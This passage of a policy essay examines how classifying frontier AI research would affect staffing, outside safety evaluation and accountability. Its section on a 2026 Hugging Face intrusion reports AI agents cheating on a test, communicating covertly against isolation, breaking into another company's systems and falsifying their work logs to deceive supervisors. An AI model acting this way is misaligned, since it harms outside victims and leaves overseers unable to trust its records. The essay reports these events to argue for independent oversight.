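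Non-citizens with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to a particular project. But under a 1995 executive order, they may not see anything that the United States would withhold from their own government. A contractor's foreign staff can't get Top Secret information or Restricted Data this way. The exception might let a few British researchers do less sensitive work, but it would do almost nothing for Chinese researchers.

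The laboratories do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. Many people born abroad have become citizens, and some of those educated abroad are American, so the share of foreign nationals was almost certainly below 70%, perhaps far below.

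The table shows how different shares of non-citizens would affect a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 researchers. It assumes that everyone needs a Top Secret clearance, that no non-citizen can get one, and that each citizen waits nine months without doing any research.

| Share of non-citizens | Researchers excluded | Citizens who wait | Researcher-years lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 600 |
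| 35% | 350 | 650 | about 490 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 375 |

This is close to a worst case. A sensible law would let existing staff keep working while investigators checked them, and would leave some research open to people without clearances. If only 100 people needed clearances, every number would be 90% lower. But each year's new recruits would still have to wait, and the excluded researchers might include those a laboratory needs most.

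Some of them would go to work for competitors abroad. Just Security points out that China recruits top researchers through state programmes, including people with no previous ties to the country. It also cites MacroPolo's finding that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. If the United States excludes such people, it could lose their work to the rival that the secrecy is supposed to hold back.

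### Vetting without exclusion

Just Security proposes to vet people according to the harm they could do, whatever their nationality. Its model is the technology control plan, which defence and semiconductor companies already use to decide which foreign employees may see export-controlled technology. The government could help with the checks, as Memorandum 11 already contemplates. There would be three levels:

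- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would face questions about travel, business interests and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would face checks modelled on those for a security clearance, with continuous monitoring afterwards.

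Just Security also proposes that, for the most sensitive jobs, Congress override state laws such as California's disclosure rules for background reports. Some foreign employees would still need an export licence for particular work, and the company would have to apply for each person separately. Chinese nationals would remain the hardest case, but the proposal would bar them only from tests designed to produce weapons information and let them use the models for other work.

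This fits the risk better than a citizenship rule, which lets in a disloyal American and keeps out a loyal Canadian. Labs would probably lose far fewer staff. But it is a plan for complying with export controls, and it would not make anyone eligible to see classified information. If Congress wanted both secrecy and foreign researchers, it would have to create a category of protected information open to people who pass these checks but lack a full clearance.

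Vetting people covers less of the research than it used to. Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and a model has no citizenship or foreign bank account for an investigator to check. Even with carefully vetted staff, laboratories would need to limit what their AI agents can read and copy, and log what the agents do.

Automation might make excluded engineers easier to replace. But excluding a senior researcher could do more damage, because one who directs many AI agents gets far more done than one working alone. A nine-month wait for a clearance would also matter more if research sped up.

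### A break-even example

Secrecy can lengthen a lead only if it slows the rival more than the leader. If secrecy reduces the leader's progress over a year by c and the rival's gains from leaks by d, both measured as shares of that year's progress, it changes the lead by d − c compared with what it would have been without secrecy.

The size of d depends on how much the rival was gaining from leaks and how much of that gain the rules stop. If leaks were worth 40% of a year's progress and secrecy stopped half of them, d would be 20%. In the table, secrecy always stops half the leaks, and the slowdown is either Aschenbrenner's 10% or a larger 30%. All the numbers are illustrative, and a week means a week of progress at the leader's old speed.

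| Rival's yearly gain from leaks | d | Change in the lead if c is 10% | Change in the lead if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | about 1 week shorter | about 12 weeks shorter |
| 40% | 20% | about 5 weeks longer | about 5 weeks shorter |
| 80% | 40% | about 16 weeks longer | about 5 weeks longer |

Aschenbrenner's argument works well in the bottom row, where the rival gets most of its progress from the leader. The top row applies if Chinese laboratories make most of their own discoveries, and there even a 10% slowdown is too much. In the middle row, whether the policy helps depends on how clumsy the rules are, and requiring every researcher to work in a SCIF could make it harmful.

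The example leaves out several things. Rivals might find another source when a leak is blocked, or hire researchers the rules exclude, and either would reduce d. A slowdown could also compound if each discovery helps produce the next. The calculation makes sense only for people who want a lead, and MIRI's researchers would see a slower leader as a benefit.

### Companies that already keep secrets

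Defenders of classification can reply that AI research already bears much of this burden. Frontier laboratories keep methods from competitors and increasingly from their own staff, and they still make rapid progress. Trading firms guard their strategies and remain very profitable. Gross suggests that large firms and those already used to secrecy may lose little from compulsory secrecy, and could gain if it holds back their competitors.

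This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates of c for OpenAI or Anthropic. But a company can quickly relax its own rules if they get in the way, for example by bringing in a foreign specialist or telling two separated teams to share their work. Under classification, a manager who did either without permission could go to prison.

We also do not know what trading firms would have discovered if they had shared more, so their success does not show that secrecy has no downside for them. They do not always keep their secrets, either. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium, accusing two traders who had moved there of taking a valuable strategy with them. The firms settled later that year.

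### What would settle the cost

Laboratories could start by giving the government a confidential count of their researchers by citizenship and by access to weights and unpublished methods. They need much of this information for visas and export controls anyway. If Congress also had current clearance times for applicants from AI companies, it could replace the guesses in the staffing table with real numbers.

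The effect on research speed is harder to measure, but Anthropic may already have some evidence. After the June 2026 export-control letter, its foreign employees lost access to two models for more than two weeks. The company could check whether teams with many foreign members finished fewer experiments during that time than teams with few. But such a short interruption would be weak evidence of how much losing people permanently would slow research.

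A laboratory could learn more by running a trial in which it moves teams into secure rooms in random order, some a few months before others, and records how long each team takes to get from an idea to a finished experiment. It should also count repeated work, since separated teams may solve the same problem without knowing it, and track how many people leave. The trial would need to run for at least a year, because Gross found that the loss of follow-on work showed up only after three or four years.

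## What would happen to outside safety research

Secrecy rules would also affect safety researchers outside the laboratories, who study and test systems that other people build. The companies already withhold much of what these researchers want to know.

### What outsiders can see now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they tell the public about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and Midjourney scored only 14. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, found that they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open, especially about how they build their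 models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The index counts only what companies disclose publicly. Some evaluators see more under private agreements, though until recently they mostly got a short testing period just before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had three weeks to test GPT-5 in 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

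Outside evaluators' access improved during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR more internal information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier projects. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

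In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

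All this access depends on the companies' consent, except for access to open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no company.

### Academic research

Academics do much of their safety research using published methods and open-weight models. They can examine an open-weight model's internals, train it to behave badly and test whether a fix works, without asking its developer.

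Classification could not recall models that people have already downloaded. But if American companies stopped publishing weights and methods, academics would have to study older American models or new Chinese ones, and might miss faults that appear only in models trained with the newest methods.

A born-secret law could also restrict academics' own discoveries. A finding that a particular reward teaches a model to skip safety checks is also data about training, and it might help a developer build a better model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and became a standard way to make commercial chatbots. Without a clear exemption, cautious universities would probably discourage their staff from doing such research.

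### Contracted testing before release

Anyone hired to test a classified model would need a clearance, and getting one could take many times longer than the three weeks METR had with GPT-5. A developer would have to delay the release, skip the outside test or use people who already had clearances, few of whom specialise in AI safety.

Most foreign evaluators could not take part. Governments might agree to admit the UK AI Security Institute, since the United States has shared nuclear weapons secrets with Britain under a 1958 agreement, but such a deal would not help a foreign employee of an American nonprofit.

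Evaluators would also need official permission to publish. Today, an evaluator who ignores a company's redaction risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, but one who published classified information could go to prison. Officials might even forbid evaluators to say that a report left something out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right matters most when the findings are favourable, because readers need to know whether the evaluator saw enough to find a problem.

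Security clearances could improve some tests, but the government can give them to evaluators without classifying the models they test. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous AI capabilities will stay classified. An evaluator with this knowledge could design a more realistic test for biological weapons risks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

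Outsiders are also useful after something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had done it. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data. They then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers.

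On July 21 OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing both models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. It said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and took no payment from it. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system for storing software packages. They exchanged more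 than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The outsiders came to a different view of the motive. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents could already produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

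The agents also learned to falsify those records, so that a log showed one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found such fakes in about 7% of the records they examined. All were small tests of the technique, but developers rely on the same kind of record to supervise their agents.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The outside report quotes a good deal of it, so readers can judge the explanation of the motive for themselves.

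Company secrecy still limited the investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough and whether its planned repairs would work. The investigators couldn't run the research prototype, which had driven most of the attack, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used that model. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They didn't receive a much larger set until their third visit, after which they substantially revised their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material.

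According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had asked for much more access. It wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

The table shows what would probably have changed if OpenAI's models and tests had been classified.

| What happened in 2026 | What classification would have required |
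|---|---|
| July 16: Hugging Face announced the intrusion | No permission under ordinary classification, because Hugging Face used its own records; a born-secret law might have covered some of the technical details |
| July 21: OpenAI said its models were responsible | Official approval |
| OpenAI told a software maker about the flaw its agents had used to reach the internet | Official approval, and possibly a government decision on whether to keep the flaw secret for its own use |
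| July 29: OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood | Clearances and a need-to-know for all three investigators |
| The investigators read transcripts and questioned nine researchers | Secure premises, and an approved AI model to help with the analysis |
| August 26: the investigators published their report | Government review as well as OpenAI's redactions |

The investigators agreed on terms eight days after OpenAI's admission and published four weeks later. People who still had to apply for clearances could not have worked that quickly. Officials might have declassified the main facts quickly, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but no rule would have required them to.

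Classified working conditions might also have prevented the intrusion. The agents reached the internet through software that fetched packages from outside, and an isolated network would have no such connection. The agents might still have found one another and falsified their records inside the laboratory, but then no outside company would have noticed. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed after the first problematic behavior before OpenAI realised that its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

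### Secret tests and who checks them

The government's own tests raise a similar problem. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. She also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access.

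Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, which shows why tests need checking. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake a flaw in the test for a weakness in the model. ExploitGym included an estimate of how many tasks were impossible, which helped the investigators explain why so many agents had tried to cheat. If the NSA's classified tests contain similar flaws, outside researchers can't find them.

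Liu proposes two remedies. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure premises and expert staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

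The published criteria would be easy to support, because they need not reveal any test questions. The research centres would be less independent than they look, because although they don't need the companies' money, they rely on government funding, and the NSA is part of the department that would choose them. The NSA also sponsors one of the centres Liu suggests. The centres might catch technical errors, but outsiders would still have to trust the result unless the centres could publish their conclusions.

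### What cleared reviewers can do

Defenders of classification can reply that a few cleared reviewers may be worth more than thousands of outsiders who never see the evidence. The nuclear weapons laboratories are their best example. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads, and specialists at each examine the other's work, using the designs themselves and the results of past nuclear tests. The laboratories' directors report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and federal law requires them to set up "red teams" to challenge the assessments.

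Cleared reviewers from outside the laboratories can also reach conclusions that the public can use. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, reviewed secret data on how plutonium ages, which uncleared scientists could not have done. It reported publicly that the plutonium in most types of warhead should last at least 100 years. This finding weakened one argument for building replacement warheads, so the reviewers were not just approving what officials wanted.

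A similar system for AI could give reviewers more access than METR and Redwood got in August. Congress could require a laboratory to let cleared reviewers run the model, read the training data and question anyone on the staff. Laboratories can also review one another without classification, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's public models.

But the nuclear system depends on two laboratories with their own designers and reputations. If the government merged the AI companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner expects, there might be no rival team left to check its work. Weapons scientists could also draw on more than 1,000 nuclear tests. AI researchers have no comparable record and still disagree about how to tell whether a model is trustworthy, so choosing a small group of reviewers in advance is riskier.

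### Goldsboro and Rocky Flats

Secrecy can keep the public from learning about a safety problem that cleared experts have found, as it did after a nuclear accident in 1961. On January 24 of that year, an American bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The crash was public knowledge, but officials said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded in an internal memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The public first read his memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

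Engineers with security clearances understood the danger of older nuclear weapons decades before the public did, but they struggled to get it fixed. Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that Sandia urged the government in 1974 to upgrade or retire weapons that lacked modern safety devices, yet some were still in service in the late 1980s. Upgrades were expensive, and the military had other priorities. Public pressure might have changed those priorities, but hardly anyone outside the weapons program knew enough about the danger to push for fixes.

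Outsiders exposed the plutonium contamination around Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. The plant had a serious fire in 1957, and the government did not tell nearby residents that plutonium had escaped. After another large fire in 1969, the radiochemist Edward Martell and a colleague tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium in it. Government scientists then confirmed the contamination and traced most of it to leaking drums of waste oil, which the plant's managers had known about for years.

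Officials could have told residents about the contamination without revealing how to make a bomb. The secrecy protected the plant from criticism at least as much as it protected the country. Current rules forbid officials from classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who can't see a document can seldom tell why it is secret.

Martell could do his work because the plutonium had left the site. A dangerous AI model inside an isolated data centre gives outsiders nothing comparable to collect. They can examine it only if the company releases it, someone leaks it or, as happened at Hugging Face, the model reaches somebody else's computers.

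Peer review is a good way to find technical faults, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think it ensures that anyone acts on them. Reviewers cleared to see classified AI research would need the right to publish at least their conclusions.

### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

The progress made during a safety pause of the kind Aschenbrenner wants would depend on how many people worked on the problem, and Kokotajlo expects a secret project to have only a few dozen safety specialists. Thirty people working for six months would do 15 person-years of work, which 1,000 outside researchers could match in less than a week. The real gap would be smaller, because many outsiders would duplicate one another's work and those without access to the model would achieve much less per person. Even so, a long pause with very few researchers may produce less than a short one with many.

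The project's leaders would also have to choose to pause. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened its security, so a company will sometimes give up speed for safety. But the intrusion was already public when OpenAI announced the slower pace. It is harder to predict what a company would do about a fault that only its staff and a few officials knew about.

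A cleared auditor could show how a secret project was using its lead by publishing a few figures:

- The share of computing power and research staff devoted to safety.
- How many training runs or releases the project had stopped or delayed because of a safety concern, and for how long.
- The usual time between someone reporting a serious fault and the project fixing it.

None of these figures would reveal a training method. If the lead grew while the share for safety stayed flat and every training run started on schedule, the project would be using its lead to build faster. Managers could relabel ordinary research as safety work, so the auditor would need to inspect samples of that work. The project should also state in advance which test results would make it stop, because its leaders will find a bad result easier to explain away once they have seen it.

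### Arrangements that would preserve outside checking

Congress could protect model weights and a few especially sensitive methods while keeping most outside research possible. A secrecy law would need at least these provisions:

- **An exemption for open research.** Anyone could study published methods and open-weight models and publish the results, including results about training. Officials who wanted to stop a particular paper would have to persuade a court.
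- **Evaluators cleared in advance.** The government would clear people from several independent organisations before they were needed, so that an investigation could start within days. Neither the developer nor the agency running the project would choose which of them investigated an incident.
- **Public verdicts on specific claims.** Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's stated safety claims and report publicly on them. A classified project could publish a claim, for example that its monitors detect attempts to falsify records, and keep the supporting evidence secret.
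- **A right to describe the gaps.** Evaluators could always say what they had asked for, what they had not seen and how this affected their conclusions. Officials would have a fixed time to request redactions.
- **Disclosure of harm to outsiders.** A laboratory whose model attacked someone else's systems would have to tell the victim at once and the public within days. The victim could publish its own records.
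- **Full access after serious incidents.** Cleared investigators could run the models involved and examine how training had produced the behavior, which METR and Redwood could not do in August.

Congress could also adopt Kokotajlo's idea of giving many uncleared researchers monitored access. Officials would probably refuse such access to models with the most dangerous abilities, so outside checking of those models would depend entirely on the cleared evaluators.

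## Who could hold a classified AI programme to account

Even if a law guarantees evaluators access and victims a warning, someone has to notice when the people running a secret programme break it. Congress, courts, journalists, state officials, investors and employees all keep some watch on private AI companies, but secrecy would shut some of them out almost completely.

### Congress

Congress would keep the most access. Its members need no security clearance, and the Constitution stops prosecutors from charging them for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. But members can only disclose information they have been given. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can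 do, even without classification.

The nearest precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in the 1946 Act and abolished in 1977. It had nine senators, nine representatives and its own cleared staff. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and the Commission later needed those bills to authorise its spending.

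The committee sometimes used these powers well. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers doubted that a reactor planned near Detroit was safe, and the Commission tried to keep their report confidential. A commissioner told the committee about it, and the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, made the dispute public. The next year Congress required the advisers to publish their reports on reactors. In 1960 members toured NATO bases in Europe that no journalist or outside scientist could have inspected. They found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs with a single American sentry on guard. Their secret report helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for those weapons.

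But the committee also wanted more bombs and more reactors. Its first Senate chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and several leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the committee had taken over part of the executive's work. It was then judging policies it had helped to make. Critics of nuclear power later said that the committee protected the industry. Secrecy wasn't the only cause of this closeness, since committees on farming and defence also grow close to what they oversee. But secrecy made the problem harder to correct, because other members of Congress could not see the evidence and mostly deferred to the few who could.

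Some Democrats now want something similar for AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee and that Senator Chris Van Hollen favours a joint one. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a new panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

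Their motive is self-interested, but they may be right. A single committee would build expertise faster, and fewer people could leak. But two or three committees with equal access would be less likely to all be won over by the same programme.

Congress may also have less financial control over a classified AI programme than it had over the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission could spend only what Congress appropriated. The large AI companies can pay for data centres themselves, so a classified programme that ran on their money could continue even if Congress refused to fund it.

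### How secrecy spreads

In 1994 Congress set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its unanimous report, published in March 1997, treated secrecy as a kind of regulation, in which officials decide what citizens may know. Ordinary regulators have to publish their rules, whereas people affected by secrecy often don't know there is anything to object to.

The commission counted roughly three million people in government and industry who could mark information as classified, most of them by carrying over earlier markings. They had little reason to hold back, because an official who marks too little can be held responsible for a leak, while hardly anyone gets into trouble for marking too much. The commission concluded that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy.

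Secrecy can also keep information from a country's leaders. Moynihan believed that the Army never told President Truman directly that it was decoding Soviet spies' cables, though historians dispute this. He thought agencies treated secrets as property, to trade or to withhold from rivals.

An AI programme could spread secrecy faster than any earlier classified programme. If officials classify a training method, a safety memo describing it becomes secret too, as do the incident report that quotes the memo and the budget request to fix the fault behind the incident. If AI agents write most of these documents, they will probably apply the markings as well, and a cautious agent could mark thousands of pages a day that no person reviews.

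### Courts and the press

Courts can hear cases about secret programmes, but the government can keep the evidence from them. The leading case began with a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. Three civilian engineers died, and their widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case.

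If a classified model attacked a company's systems, the company could face the same obstacle. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If the agents had belonged to a secret programme, the federal government could have asked the court to exclude the logs, and without them the state might have had no case.

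People also have to know about a programme before they can challenge it. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was listening to them. That June, Edward Snowden leaked an order making Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that collecting the records was illegal. A secret court had been approving the practice since 2006 after hearing only the government's side.

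Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to order it, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. This works if the developer can answer the government's evidence. In a classified programme, the government might be both the developer and the only party allowed to bring a case, and then probably no one would ask a judge to intervene.

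The press would depend on sources who risked prison by talking. Much of what the public knows about the NSA's request to pause cryptography research came from anonymous sources. Nobody has reported that the request was classified, so those sources may have risked only their jobs. Prosecutors have never convicted an American newspaper under the Espionage Act for publishing defence secrets. But Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose such secrets, so editors can't assume that prosecutors will only ever charge the source.

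### States, shareholders and boards

California is planning much closer supervision of AI companies. In November an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license independent auditors, order emergency shutdowns and receive reports of critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also wants companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A federal classification order could block nearly all of these measures without mentioning California, because state-licensed auditors could not enter a secure site or receive an incident report without federal permission.

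Nuclear law went further and took away the states' authority over radiation safety. In the early 1970s the courts stopped Minnesota from setting stricter limits on a power plant's radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission had set. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its ban on new nuclear plants, but only because the state had economic reasons for it. Congress could write an AI secrecy law that preserved the states' safety powers. If Congress copied the nuclear model instead, California might have to justify a shutdown order on grounds other than safety.

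Shareholders would still see how much money a company made or lost, but not why, because securities rules don't require companies to disclose classified information. Northrop Grumman, which builds the secret B-21 bomber, told investors in January 2024 that it expected to lose about $1.6 billion on the first aircraft, but could not publish the engineering details. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share offering that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A classified laboratory could still publish that warning, but it might not be able to describe the test result that made it urgent.

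Even a company's own directors can lose access to classified work. Under the rules for defence contractors, directors without clearances may keep their seats if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees safety decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That committee exists partly because of public pressure. In April 2025, former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*. The attorneys general let a revised plan proceed that October on conditions that kept the safety committee under the nonprofit. If the committee's members lacked clearances, they could not be told about the classified work they were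 supposed to oversee.

### Employees

Employees usually learn about a problem first, and California protects some of them if they report it. Under SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, frontier developers may not punish employees for reporting the most serious safety risks if their job is to assess or manage those risks. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking SB 53's other rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they are doing about it.

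The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Newsom's panel would extend it to contractors and former employees. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors nationwide and let them take a complaint to the Labor Department and then to court. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

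People with clearances have narrower options. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count as urgent concerns. If a researcher thought a secret model was too dangerous to keep training, officials could easily call that a policy disagreement. The law also might not apply if the programme belonged to a part of the government outside the intelligence agencies.

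The procedure can also fail when the complaint concerns someone powerful. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress past the seven-day deadline. Congress got it because the inspector general told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

| | Safety staff at a private laboratory in California | Staff on a classified intelligence programme |
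|---|---|---|
| Whom they may tell | Certain people in the company, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors, an inspector general, and the intelligence committees by a set procedure |
| Who hears a complaint of retaliation | A court | Officials in the executive branch |
| What telling a journalist can cost | The job, and perhaps a lawsuit | The clearance, and up to 10 years in prison on each count |

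Using the proper channels doesn't guarantee safety either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to his superiors, the Defense Department's inspector general and congressional staff about a wasteful surveillance programme. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. American courts generally don't let a defendant in such a case argue that the disclosure served the public.

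### The OpenAI dismissals

A company can punish staff for sharing information even when none of it is classified. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all recently criticised AI companies or warned about AI in public.

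Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and had failed to get IT to remove her access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports these accounts.

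OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the researchers' open letter had left out a "significant breach of trust", but it did not specify the breach. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say in the letter that they consulted directors and top executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

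Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company hasn't published its evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi largely sides with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and practical reasons for saying so little. One of Balesni's fears has not come true, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. The fear that colleagues will now keep quiet is harder to test. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which would help honest employees whichever account is true.

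SB 53 probably would not have protected anyone who shared information with METR, which is neither a government body nor part of the company. Still, the three researchers could name themselves, publish their letter and dispute the company's account in the press. If the information had been classified, prosecutors might have become involved, and the researchers would probably have had to submit the letter to officials before publishing it. Without clearances, they also could not have done similar work at another classified laboratory.

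### One secret project and the danger of a coup

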